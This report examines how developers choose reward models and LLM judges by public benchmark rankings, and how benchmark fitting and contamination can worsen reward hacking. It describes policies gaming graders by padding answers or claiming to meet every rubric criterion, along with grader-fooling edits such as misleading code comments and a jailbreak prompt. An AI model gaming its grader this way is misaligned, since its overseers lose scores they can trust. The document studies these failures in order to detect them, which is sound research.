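# Choosing AI graders by public benchmarks, and what it does to reward hacking

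## Graders, the benchmarks that rank them, and how developers use the rankings

Developers train and test large language models with automatic graders, which are models that score or compare another model's outputs. They use graders because human markers are too slow and expensive for the volume of text that training produces. But graders make mistakes, and a model trained against one can learn to earn high scores by exploiting those mistakes instead of doing the task well. Researchers call this reward hacking. To find graders with fewer errors, developers test them on public benchmarks, which rank graders by how often they pick the better answer. When developers tune and choose graders by these rankings, the errors that the benchmarks miss may add to reward hacking in models trained against the top-ranked grader.

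### Reward models and judges

Most graders are either reward models or judges. A reward model learns from preference data, which consists of prompts with two answers each, one marked as better by a person or another model. It then gives any new answer a single number. A judge is a language model that a developer prompts or trains to give a verdict, often against a rubric (a written list of criteria). *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) points out that reward models and evaluation metrics, including judges, do the same job of scoring the quality of a text, although the researchers who build reward models and those who build metrics seldom cite each other.

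The usual reward model rests on a formula for paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, the paper behind one of the main grader benchmarks, give it in its standard form. If r(x, y) is the score for answer y to prompt x, the probability that the first of two answers is the better one is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

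If the reward model gives one answer 2.0 and the other 1.0, the formula yields 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would also yield 73%. Training adjusts the model to lower log(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen)) over all the labelled pairs. For this pair, that expression equals 0.31 if the labellers preferred the answer that scored 2.0, and 1.31, about four times as much, if they preferred the other. The procedure does not tie scores to quality for kinds of answer that never appeared in the pairs.

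A judge writes out its reasoning before it gives a score. The judge in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on a small open model, reads a conversation and two candidate replies. It analyzes the strengths and weaknesses of both, then scores each reply's helpfulness from 1 to 5 and gives the pair a ranking score from 1 (the first reply is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). Many papers call a trained judge of this kind a generative reward model.

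The policy is the model that a developer trains or steers with the grader's scores. The simplest way to steer it is best-of-n, which leaves the policy unchanged. The developer samples n answers from the policy, scores them with the grader, and keeps the one with the highest score. Malik and colleagues, for example, sampled 16 answers to each prompt and, for each grader, kept the answer it scored highest.

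Reinforcement learning goes further by changing the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Each training step in *Nemotron 3 Nano* uses 128 prompts with 16 replies each, or 2,048 replies to grade. Comparing every reply with every other would take 120 comparisons per prompt, so NVIDIA arranges the replies in a circle and compares each only with the next, which takes 16. The judge sees each pair twice, with the order swapped, to offset any bias toward the reply shown first. A reply's basic reward is its average score across the two pairs it appears in. If the judge consistently overrates some feature of the text, every training step passes that bias on to the policy.

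Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, explain that during training the policy's text moves further and further from the data the reward model learned from, so the reward model has to extrapolate. Even a small rewording is strictly a new case for the reward model, which helps explain why a score can change when the meaning has not. At some point the grader's score keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls. True reward here means the quality the grader is supposed to measure or, in an experiment, a stronger measure that stands in for it. This stage is called overoptimisation, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) is the standard study of it.

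### How a benchmark scores a grader

A grader benchmark is a dataset in which the better and worse answers are already known. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first widely used one. Each item has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, and the rejected answer is worse for a subtle but checkable reason, such as a bug in the code or a wrong fact. The grader scores both answers and gets the item right if the chosen answer scores higher. Its accuracy is the share of items it gets right, and random guessing would get 50%.

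Each RewardBench 2 item has one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing yields 25%. One mathematics item asks what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The right answer is acute and scalene, and all three wrong answers include obtuse. A grader that gave the right answer 1.4 and the wrong ones 0.9, 1.1 and 1.6 would order two of the three pairs correctly but earn nothing for the item, because the right answer has to beat all three. An accuracy of 70% is therefore harder to reach on RewardBench 2 than on a benchmark of pairs. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench, partly because the questions are also harder.

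The overall score is the average of six domain scores, weighted equally regardless of how many items each domain has. One domain, on questions with several valid answers, has its own scoring rule. The domain for precise instructions has 160 items and the one for staying on topic has 495, so a single item changes the overall score by 0.10 points in the first and 0.03 in the second. In the table that Malik and colleagues published, the eighth-place grader scored 76.7 and the ninth and tenth scored 76.5, a gap that two items on precise instructions would close.

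Anyone can download the questions and labels of benchmarks like these, so a grader's result on them is a public score. The alternative is a private test, a labelled set that the people who build the candidate graders cannot see.

### Goodhart's law at two levels

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it to control something. People in machine learning usually say that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, as in the survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025). This version is vague about the mechanism. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms, and all four can affect graders.

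The regressional Goodhart effect requires only noise in the score. The score M is the true quality G plus an error, so picking the answer with the highest M selects partly for high G and partly for a lucky error. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point above average in quality. Best-of-n sampling has this problem even when the grader is unbiased. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental Goodhart effect, since it affects every inexact measure.

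Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection produces cases outside the range where the relationship between a measure and the goal holds. For example, a reward model trained on answers with up to three citations might correctly learn that, within that range, answers with more citations tend to be better. If a policy then writes thirty citations per page, nobody has checked whether the pattern still holds.

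In the causal kind, the measure is correlated with the goal, but acting to raise the measure breaks the correlation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* works through the standard example, answer length. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may come to use length as a sign of quality. The policy then learns to pad its answers, which raises its score without adding information.

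Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. For example, a policy that has worked out what its judge looks for might add a sentence claiming that the answer meets every criterion in the rubric. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not consider this kind because the models of 2022 were too weak to do it, and warned that its results might not hold for models that could.

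All four examples so far concern a policy that optimises against a grader. A developer, or the whole field of developers, is a second optimiser when improving and selecting graders by their benchmark scores, and the same mechanisms apply. Among many graders with similar abilities, the one at the top of the table probably owes its rank partly to luck. Training a grader on pairs that resemble the benchmark's is close to a case in Manheim and Garrabrant, where a teacher drills pupils in test-taking, which raises their scores but makes a score on one test a worse guide to performance on another. The optimisation can also be adversarial, since an organisation that wants people to download its reward model knows that they will look at the leaderboard. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such incentives to the possibly apocryphal story of the colonial bounty on dead cobras, which led people to breed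 cobras. A second-order Goodhart effect occurs when a grader benchmark becomes a worse guide because developers tune or choose graders to score well on it.

In the mildest case, the top scorer is better than a typical candidate, but by less than its lead suggests. If noise is the only problem, the result is no worse than this, because in the regressional model a higher score still means higher expected quality. In a worse case, the benchmark stops helping. Among decent candidates that were all trained with the same test in mind, rank may have no relation to how well the policy will turn out.

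At worst, the benchmark favours graders that are easier to exploit. Noise alone cannot cause this. Some property must both raise a grader's accuracy on the benchmark and make the grader easier to fool. For instance, if the correct answers in a benchmark happened to sound more confident, a reward model that favoured a confident tone would rank higher, and a policy trained against it would soon learn to sound confident whether or not it was right. This report uses "compounding" to mean that choosing a grader by public score makes the policy's reward hacking worse than choosing it another way would. Any claim of compounding must name the alternative, because choosing by public ranking can lead to less reward hacking than choosing at random but more than choosing by a private test.

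### How much developers rely on public scores

Benchmark scores matter only if developers act on them. Developers can use the scores to choose an off-the-shelf grader, the base model and data mix for a grader of their own, which checkpoint (a saved state from the training run) to keep, the wording of a judge's prompt, and the threshold above which an answer counts as good enough.

The clearest case of choosing an off-the-shelf grader is *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open family of multilingual language models. To align the models on uncontroversial topics, the developers scored training answers with an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which they describe as ranking highly on reward model benchmarks as of summer 2025. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the paper that introduced the grader, confirms this, reporting an average of 85.8 over seven public benchmarks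 and a score of 96.4 on RewardBench. The *Apertus* report doesn't say that the ranking was a reason for the choice, though that is the obvious inference. The developers did not simply choose the model with the highest average, since a sibling model in the same Skywork table averages 88.6.

Download figures are weak evidence of the same pattern. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that an earlier Skywork model ranked first on RewardBench when it came out and is also the most downloaded dedicated reward model among those in the study. People may have downloaded it for its rank, for its convenient size or because others had. Some of those downloads are for research. For example, *reWordBench* (2025), a study of how graders handle reworded inputs, chose its models from the RewardBench top ten on one day in December 2024. That is a sensible way to choose models to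 study, but it is little evidence of which ones developers use in training.

The choice of base models and data is tied more closely to public scores, because a benchmark is often the only measure available. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) predicts RewardBench performance and finds that a better base model improves it by up to 14% over the most common choice. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models with different base models, data, learning rates and numbers of passes over the data. With one 8-billion-parameter base model, the best run on one preference dataset scored 63.5 on RewardBench 2, the best on another 66.7, and the best on both together 68.2. They state that they did not tune the benchmark to their own models, and that they tuned the models for downstream performance or open-ended exploration. But a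 developer with no other evidence would pick the combined data. Developers also reuse data from high-ranking graders. Among the graders in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, the one with the highest RewardBench score, 95.0, was trained on data derived from Skywork's.

NVIDIA tracked its judge during training on two public benchmarks, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, and on an internal validation set. *Nemotron 3 Nano* does not state which of these, if any, NVIDIA used to decide when to stop, and the choice may have mattered little because all three scores rose steadily together. It can matter in other training runs. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports one in which the most accurate checkpoint was not the best one to train a policy with. Malik and colleagues prompted each judge in two ways, asking it either to pick the best of four answers or to rate each answer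 separately, and reported whichever scored higher. Anyone who copies the better setting has chosen a prompt by its public benchmark score. There is less published evidence about developers using benchmarks to choose thresholds.

Several developers have gone on record as distrusting the scores. Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) compared its own reward model with three others on three public benchmarks and on an in-house set of Chinese preferences:

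| Reward model | RewardBench | RMB | PPE (objective tasks) | In-house Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 94.10 | 64.57 | 63.62 | 59.95 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 92.00 | 59.83 | 60.64 | 50.46 |
| Qwen2.5-RM-72B | 91.59 | 68.71 | 69.85 | 61.27 |
| Athene-RM-70B | 88.32 | 73.98 | 69.09 | 61.11 |

Of the four graders in the table, the one that ranks first on RewardBench ranks third on every other benchmark, and the one that ranks last on RewardBench ranks first or second on the others. The Qwen team suggests that overoptimisation on a single benchmark may be triggering Goodhart's law. But the table covers only four graders, one of them the team's own, and the benchmarks may simply measure different skills. The team also concluded, after repeated experiments, that a grader with a higher benchmark score does not necessarily produce a better policy after reinforcement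 learning, which is a more serious problem for choosing graders by benchmark. *R-Align* (2026) describes two judges with similar benchmark accuracy that led to very different policies.

The Chinese company MiniMax reports in *MiniMax-M1* (2025) that testing judges and correcting their bias toward long answers before training often failed to keep that bias from influencing the policy once training began. MiniMax therefore monitors answer length during the run and recalibrates the judge as soon as the policy starts lengthening its answers to score higher.

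### Choosing a judge by meta-evaluation

The best-documented case of choosing a grader comes from evaluation, where the grader marks finished work and no policy is trained against it. In *PaperBench*, a benchmark from OpenAI, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) ask AI agents to replicate machine learning papers from scratch. An expert needs tens of hours to mark one attempt by hand, so they built JudgeEval, a small benchmark for choosing an AI grader. It contains attempts to replicate five papers, with human marks for each pass-or-fail requirement in a detailed rubric. Checking a grader against human marks is called meta-evaluation.

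The team tested five models as judges, giving each the same instructions and tooling. It scored them by F1, which combines the share of a judge's passes that are correct with the share of true passes it finds, averaged here over both verdicts and across papers. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.59 at $8 per paper, GPT-4o 0.73 at $120, o1-mini 0.78 at $72, o3-mini 0.83 at $66, and o1 0.84 at $830. The team chose o3-mini, which scored 0.01 lower than o1 but cost over 90% less. That seems clearly right, and it shows that a team can document choosing a grader by score without choosing the top scorer.

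Conditions for choosing a judge by its JudgeEval score were unusually favourable. JudgeEval was new, so nobody could have tuned a model to it. There were only five candidates, and four of JudgeEval's five papers came from the benchmark that the judge would go on to mark. A developer who does the same today has less assurance, because JudgeEval is now public. Starace and colleagues also acknowledge that their judge is less accurate than an expert and ask for stress tests with adversarial submissions, the kind of pressure a policy under training would apply.

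In HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 benchmark of health conversations, a language model similarly marks answers against rubrics, and OpenAI checks the marking against physicians' verdicts. Agreement with physicians is a good reason to trust a judge. It is weaker evidence that a developer chose the judge for that agreement, since the developer could just as easily have measured it after choosing.

Both benchmarks come from a leading laboratory, but neither shows how OpenAI chooses the graders that train its flagship models, and the cases above do not show conclusively how Anthropic or Google choose theirs. There is some reason to think that such laboratories depend less on public rankings than smaller developers do. Gehrmann argues that a reward model for a commercial assistant has to encode its owner's policies, such as which requests to refuse, and that this makes reward models from different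 organisations hard to compare and general benchmarks of doubtful use. If so, the worry about public scores applies mostly to teams that download graders or build them from public data. Malik and colleagues warn such teams against simply using the top model on their benchmark for reinforcement learning, although they accept the ranking as a guide for best-of-n. In the published record, developers use public scores mainly to shortlist graders and check progress. Plausibly, they often use the scores to make the final choice too, but hardly any have documented doing so.

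### An invented team with twenty candidates

In a hypothetical example, a team wants to train a chat assistant with reinforcement learning and has to choose among twenty candidate graders. Five are downloaded reward models that rank high on a public leaderboard. Twelve are reward models the team trained itself, using each combination of two base models and three data mixes and keeping two checkpoints from each run. The other three are the same language model used as a judge with three different prompts.

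The team has run all twenty graders on a public benchmark of 1,000 items, each with one right answer among four. Accuracies range from 68% to 81%. The leader, at 81.0%, is one of the team's own reward models, and a downloaded one follows at 80.2%. The (still invented) budget covers only two full reinforcement learning runs, so the team cannot try every grader and compare the resulting policies. One reason for caution about choosing the leader is that the team revised its data mix twice, each time after reading the benchmark items that the team's earlier graders had got wrong.

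## Checking whether a grader was fitted to the benchmark

The invented team's leading grader reached 81.0% after the team had twice revised its training data to fix errors on the same benchmark. Some of that accuracy may be benchmark-specific gain, which comes from fitting one benchmark and doesn't carry over to other data. The benchmark's items may have got into the training data, or the developer may have chosen data, answer formats or settings that suit the benchmark without using any of its items. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), a study of test questions in training data, calls the first "benchleaking" and the second "benchmaxxing". A search for copied text can find benchleaking but not benchmaxxing.

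### Top scores since 2024

The table shows the best scores on four grader benchmarks, all taken from the comparisons in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. RM-Bench pairs answers that differ slightly in content and varies their style to test whether style distracts the grader. JudgeBench pairs a correct and an incorrect answer to hard questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The last column gives the scores of the flagship model from Skywork AI, part of the Chinese company Kunlun. It is an 8-billion-parameter reward model whose full name ends in "40M".

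| Benchmark | Released | Best outside grader from 2024 | Best outside grader by July 2025 | Skywork flagship, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | March 2024 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 97.8 |
| RM-Bench | October 2024 | 75.4 | 83.9 | 96.0 |
| JudgeBench | October 2024 | 79.3 | 86.2 | 83.4 |
| RewardBench 2 | June 2025 | 76.7 | 82.1 | 86.5 |

These figures are from mid-2025, and newer graders may have passed them. Within months of RewardBench's release, the top scores were already close to the maximum. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), the paper on Skywork's first generation of graders, gives 92.7 as the best earlier score and 93.8 for the larger Skywork model, which led the leaderboard in October 2024. RewardBench has 2,985 items, so a score of 97.8 means about 66 errors if every item counts equally. Some of the benchmark's labels are probably wrong, and a grader is marked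 correct on those items only if it repeats the mistake. As scores approach 100%, these items make up a larger share of the remaining possible gains.

A rising top score is weak evidence of fitting, because graders may have improved. The spread of scores below the top is more informative. *Skywork-Reward-V2* compares 31 leading open reward models and finds that as RewardBench scores go from about 80 to over 90, scores on other benchmarks may rise, fall or stay the same. It also reports that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench share a base model or were trained on very similar data. A developer who picked from the top of that leaderboard was mostly choosing among similar models, which probably also shared weaknesses.

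### RewardBench 2 and "metric capture"

Malik and colleagues wrote a successor to RewardBench because scores at the top had become crowded. They began with about 3,000 prompts and kept 1,865 after filtering and manual checks. About 70% of those are unpublished questions that people had typed into chatbots, which the WildChat project collected with their consent. Most earlier grader benchmarks reused prompts from well-known tests of language models, which a grader's base model might already have seen. Malik and colleagues checked their prompts for overlap with twenty such tests and found none.

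Twenty models, and in some cases people, wrote the answers. The team decided which answers were right in different ways for different domains. For factual questions, two language models judged each answer separately, and the team kept only the answers on which they agreed. Small programs checked whether answers followed precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter u. People verified every mathematics item. For the items on staying on topic, a language model slightly altered the prompt so that answers to the new version would miss the point of the original. The team checked this method by hand, but not every item. The labels are therefore more reliable in some domains than in others.

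Much of the 20-point fall in scores from the first RewardBench may come from the harder questions and the new format, not from fitting. Suppose a grader prefers the right answer to any given wrong one 93% of the time. If its errors are independent, it will prefer the right answer to all three wrong ones in the new format 0.93³ of the time, or about 80%. The format alone would lower its score by 13 points, or by fewer if one weakness tends to cause several errors on the same question.

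A grader fitted to RewardBench would lose more points on RewardBench 2 than other graders do. In Skywork's tables, the reward model InternLM2-20B scores 90.2 on RewardBench and a smaller one, FsfairX, scores 84.7. On RewardBench 2 their order reverses, with InternLM2-20B at 56.3 and FsfairX at 62.9. Malik and colleagues compared scores on the two versions across all their graders and found a weaker correlation for outside graders than for the ones they had trained themselves. They take this as a sign of possible "metric capture" of the first version, meaning that outside developers may have tuned their graders to RewardBench until its scores stopped reflecting general quality.

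The weaker correlation among outside graders could also come from other differences between the two groups. The team's own graders came from one code library, two data mixes and a handful of base models, so whatever helped on one version probably helped on the other. Outside graders differ in many more ways. The best of them also score within a few points of each other on RewardBench, which lowers the correlation even if nobody tuned a grader to the benchmark. A better test would compare graders from before March 2024, when RewardBench came out, with later graders that have the same RewardBench score. If the later ones did consistently worse on new questions, the case for metric capture would be much stronger.

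### An overlap that did not raise the score

For its first generation of graders, Skywork selected about 80,000 preference pairs from a public pool of 378,000. The RewardBench team then told Skywork that about 5,000 of the prompts might overlap with the benchmark. Those prompts came from Magpie Ultra, a dataset made by giving a language model only the opening of a conversation and letting it write both the user's question and the answers. The RewardBench team suspects that the model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, had trained on those prompts and was reproducing them. RewardBench had borrowed prompts from sources that drew on popular training sets. So a benchmark's questions can end up in a grader's training data even if nobody copied them from the benchmark.

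Liu and colleagues measured the overlap between the training data and the benchmark using the RewardBench team's script, which looks for runs of seven or more words that appear in both.

| Preference dataset | Training prompts flagged | RewardBench prompts matched |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork 80K, v0.1 | 5,402 | 673 |
| Skywork 80K, v0.2 (cleaned) | 445 | 460 |
| Preference 700K | 15,349 | 800 |
| Nectar | 2,394 | 381 |

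Preference 700K and Nectar are widely used public datasets, so the problem extended well beyond Skywork. Cleaning removed over 90% of the flagged training prompts, but two-thirds of the matched RewardBench prompts still had a match in the data.

Retraining on the cleaned data raised the RewardBench score of the 8-billion-parameter model from 92.5 to 93.1 and that of the 27-billion-parameter model from 93.8 to 94.3. If the overlap had inflated the scores, they should have fallen. Removing every remaining match made almost no further difference. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the retraining also used a small validation set to choose when to stop, but it is decent evidence that this overlap gave Skywork no advantage. The script had matched prompts, and a shared prompt helps a grader only if the training pair also teaches the preference the benchmark counts as correct.

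Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the removed pairs taught preferences that conflicted with RewardBench's. If that is right, the cleaning may have fitted the data more closely to the benchmark by removing pairs that disagreed with it on the prompts it tests. Later results in Skywork's own tables are consistent with this. Both models trained on the cleaned data score lower than the originals on RewardBench 2 (by 1.3 and 0.5 points) and on RM-Bench (by 7.1 and 0.9). However, results on the other benchmarks are mixed, and two pairs of training runs are too few to be conclusive.

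The same paper describes a subtler kind of tuning. After the release, the team inspected and filtered its data further, which raised the larger model's RewardBench score by three points, to 96.8, and the smaller model's to 95.5. The team held these models back for more testing, partly because it could not tell whether the gains reflected overfitting or a better training signal. It couldn't have settled that question by searching for copied text.

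### The five-letter test

Skywork's second generation of graders, released in July 2025, drew on 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. People and language models selected and corrected 26 million of them for the main series. The flagship also learned from discarded pairs with their labels reversed. Skywork published the models but not the data.

In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Zhilin Wang (2025), a co-author of the competing HelpSteer preference data, gave two main reasons for thinking the results looked too good. The flagship beat earlier reward models on all seven benchmarks, although scores on some of those benchmarks barely correlate. It also did about as well on JudgeBench as OpenAI's o3-mini, which writes out long chains of reasoning before answering, whereas a reward model produces only a number.

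Wang didn't have the training data, so he tested for fitting indirectly, using JudgeBench's 154 knowledge items. These are multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a public exam-style benchmark. Each prompt ends with an instruction to repeat the chosen letter five times, so an answer of K becomes KKKKK. The instruction makes answers easy for a program to extract and doesn't affect which answer is correct. Wang deleted the instruction from the prompts and the five-letter strings from the answers. Each answer still stated its chosen letter once, so a grader that judged the content should have scored about the same.

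| Skywork reward model | Original | Instruction removed | Items lost, of 154 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B V2-40M (flagship) | 80.5% | 66.9% | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B V2 | 74.7% | 70.1% | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B V2 | 69.5% | 63.6% | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B v0.1 | 58.5% | 53.0% | 8 or 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B v0.2 | 59.7% | 53.9% | 9 |

Every model lost at least seven items, so part of the flagship's drop is probably a general effect of the edit. A string of five identical letters is easy to find, and an answer that stops without one may look unfinished. But the flagship lost two to three times as many items as each of the other models. Having more correct answers to lose explains little of that difference, because the flagship lost 17% of its correct answers and the other models lost between 6% and 10% of theirs.

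Chance is harder to rule out with only 154 items. The closest comparison is with the second model in the table, which has the same base model and lost 14 fewer items. If every changed item went from right to wrong, and the two models' changes were independent, that gap would be about 2.8 standard errors. But Wang's post gives only the totals, so some items may have gone from wrong to right. If ten items in each model had done so, offset by ten more losses, the gap would be only 1.7 standard errors. Rerunning the benchmark also shifts the scores a little. Wang's original figures for the three second-generation models differ from Skywork's by one to three items.

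Even so, the flagship's score fell on the knowledge items, where its lead had been most surprising. By Skywork's figures, it got 19 more of the 154 knowledge items right than o3-mini did at o3-mini's highest reasoning setting, but it trailed o3-mini on reasoning and coding. Without the instruction, the flagship scored 66.9% on knowledge, about the same as the 67.5% o3-mini had scored with it.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes its safeguards against leaks in detail. Skywork removed any training example that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt. It later searched for runs as short as five words, in the answers as well as the prompts, and had a language model sort the matches. It found no further contamination. The paper doesn't discuss the five-letter instruction, but the instruction's first sentence is 15 words long, so the filter should have removed every training prompt that contained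 it word for word. If the filter worked, the flagship must have picked up its sensitivity some other way, perhaps from a reworded instruction or from answers with repeated letters. The base model alone is an unlikely source, since the second model in the table has the same base.

Wang also objected that the paper had no results from training a policy. The current version reports good results for the main series but none for the flagship. To align its models, the *Apertus* project chose the 8-billion-parameter Skywork grader that lost seven items, so the flagship's result is weak evidence against that choice.

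The test gives fairly good evidence that the flagship relied on JudgeBench's format more than its siblings did. It doesn't show that the flagship had seen the questions, and Zhilin Wang says only that the model "possibly (but not definitively)" gamed the benchmark. Skywork could help settle the question by releasing the data, but Wang points out that developers have an incentive not to, because those who publish their data face checks that others avoid.

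### Changing the wording of a benchmark

*reWordBench* applies the same idea to the first RewardBench on a larger scale. It alters the items in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better, then measures how much accuracy each grader loses. Some changes add irrelevant material, such as quotation marks or a random web address. Others imitate ordinary noise, such as typos, paraphrases and machine translation into Spanish and back. The rest are specific to particular domains, such as shortening variable names in code or adding a jailbreak prompt to a harmful request. The study covers seven reward models and three judges, all near the top of RewardBench.

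The most direct evidence of fitting comes from RewardBench's mathematics items, where the right answer always puts its result in a box and the wrong answer always puts its result under a heading. A grader could therefore do well by preferring boxes. Swapping the two formats doesn't affect which answer is correct, but when the study did so, Skywork's cleaned 8-billion-parameter model fell from 95% to 73%, and one of the two largest judges, also from Skywork, fell from 97% to 83%. InternLM2-20B, which learned from a private dataset, went from 94% to 95%, so at least one strong grader didn't depend on the formats.

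Other changes had very different effects. These results are for the same Skywork model:

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Ten quotation marks around each text | 91% | 92% |
| Random typing errors (nearby keys) | 91% | 87% |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 91% | 75% |
| Lookalike characters from other alphabets | 90% | 59% |
| "Bad" after each line of correct code, "good" after each line of wrong code | 93% | 22% |

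The last result is far below the 50% that guessing would give, but it is weak evidence that the grader was fitted to RewardBench. The comments might also mislead a grader with no exposure to RewardBench, or a hurried human reviewer. A grader can lose accuracy on altered text simply because it is brittle.

The researchers also trained their own reward model on HelpSteer2, a small dataset of open-ended conversations, with no attempt to climb the leaderboard. It can serve as a rough control, though the study doesn't present it as one. On paraphrased items, this model lost 5.0 points in ordinary chat, 6.6 in difficult chat and 11.8 in safety. Most of the leading graders lost between 8 and 16 points on paraphrased items from those domains combined. Much of their loss therefore looks like ordinary brittleness, and fitting may account for the rest. The comparison can't give a precise split because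 the models also differ in size and data.

The starting accuracy of two of the seven reward models looks wrong. *reWordBench* reports 79% on the unaltered items for Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, whereas Liu and colleagues report 94.3%, with at least 89.9% in every category. QRM-Llama3.1-8B starts at 71%, compared with 93.1% in Skywork's tables. *reWordBench* averages its items differently from RewardBench, but that is unlikely to explain gaps this large. A difference in how the models were run seems more plausible, so these two models' drops in accuracy on the altered items deserve less weight.

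The rankings changed too. Of the seven reward models, the one that was most accurate on the unaltered items lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes. That should worry anyone who chooses a grader by rank, although noise alone could reorder leaders separated by a point or two.

The study also trained a grader to resist rewording. Its training data gave each answer y a target score s, and a language model supplied a paraphrase ỹ. Training then minimised

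$$(r(x,y)-s)^2 + \alpha\,(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde{y}))^2$$

The first term pulls the score towards its target, and the second penalises any difference between the scores of the original and the paraphrase. The weight α was 10. On the original items in difficult chat, the new grader scored 66.4% and a grader with standard training scored 70.6%, so a team that looked only at the public score would have chosen the standard grader. On the altered items, the new grader did better, with 57.7% against 54.1%. When each grader picked the best of 64 answers, a separate language model preferred the new grader's picks in up to 59% of cases.

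### A procedure, and what each step misses

A team can combine these methods into four checks, starting with the training data and ending with the grader's behaviour. In each check, it should give every candidate the same test and look for a grader whose score drops much more than the others'. A drop that all the graders share probably comes from the test.

The first check is an overlap search, which compares the benchmark with the training data and flags shared runs of words. It should cover answers as well as prompts, since a shared prompt with a different preference may do no harm or even lower the score. The team can recalculate each grader's accuracy without the flagged items. Suppose the hypothetical team finds 40 of the benchmark's 1,000 items in its own data. Its leading grader got 38 of them right, and the downloaded runner-up got 33. On the other 960 items, the leading grader is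 right on 772 and the runner-up on 769, so the lead shrinks from 0.8 percentage points to 0.3.

An overlap search misses reworded questions and shuffled answer options, and it can't be done when a developer keeps its data private. It also misses whatever the base model saw before anyone trained it as a grader. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tests for this by giving a base model a few solved examples and a question, then letting it keep writing after it has answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then recited other questions from the same test. It reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a public set of programming problems, together with their reference solutions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. The study covers no grader benchmarks, but RM-Bench takes some of its prompts from HumanEval, so a grader built on a base model like Baidu's might recognise correct code from memory. Because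 the method counts only exact matches of question and solution, apart from capitals and spacing, a model with a low count may still have seen the test.

Statistical detectors are meant to help identify contamination when the training data is unavailable. Most rely on a model being more confident about text it has seen. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten detectors on models they had deliberately trained on half the questions in six benchmarks. The training raised one model's average score from 38.4 to 47.2. At first, the best detector could distinguish seen from unseen questions 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but it needed to know what kind of data the model had trained on. Several simpler detectors reached about 73%.

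The researchers then gave the model a short run of reinforcement learning, and every detector got worse. The model kept much of its unearned gain, scoring 45.6 against 40.5 for a counterpart that had never seen the questions. When the researchers instead added the leaked questions as the last step in training a finished reasoning model, most detectors did little better than chance. The model had become more confident about similar questions it had not seen, so its confidence no longer distinguished them from the leaked ones. The experiments did not include graders, but a judge that learns to reason through reinforcement learning is much the same kind of model. A reward model that outputs a single number gives these detectors even less to examine. If such a detector finds no leak, that is only weak evidence that the grader never saw the benchmark's questions.

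The second check, paraphrasing the benchmark items, doesn't require the training data and can expose memorised wording. In the example, the team has a language model reword all 1,000 items. The leading grader's score falls from 81.0% to 74.0%, while the typical candidate loses four points. The extra three points may be benchmark-specific gain. Someone has to read a sample of the rewritten items, because a careless paraphrase can introduce an error into the right answer or remove one from a wrong answer. The check also misses a grader that has learned which facts the benchmark tests or which style of answer its labels favour, because rewording the items won't lower its score.

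Artefact removal deals with some of that. The team looks for surface features that go with the right answers, such as length, formatting or a stock phrase, and then deletes them or gives them to every answer. The harshest version moves the feature from the right answers to the wrong ones, so that a grader that relied on it will now prefer the wrong answer. The five-letter test and the swapped mathematics formats both worked this way, and both depended on somebody noticing the artefact first. A team can search more systematically by training a simple classifier on surface features alone. If the classifier beats guessing, the benchmark contains a shortcut. This search will still miss shortcuts that involve meaning, such as choosing the cautious answer when it is usually right.

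The last check is to compare the candidates on a newer benchmark, preferably one released after the developers finished their graders. This can reveal any kind of tuning, including the invented team's habit of reading its graders' mistakes. But a fall in rank may only mean that the two benchmarks test different skills. A newer benchmark can also share the old one's blind spots, especially if the same people built both. QRM-Gemma-2-27B scores 94.4 on RewardBench and 76.7 on RewardBench 2, which puts it among the best graders from 2024 on both. But it scores 57.5 on JudgeBench and 52.3 on a large set of human preferences from the public voting site Chatbot Arena, where guessing would give 50. Skywork may have run the model incorrectly, but a team that had checked only the two RewardBench versions would have seen no reason to investigate.

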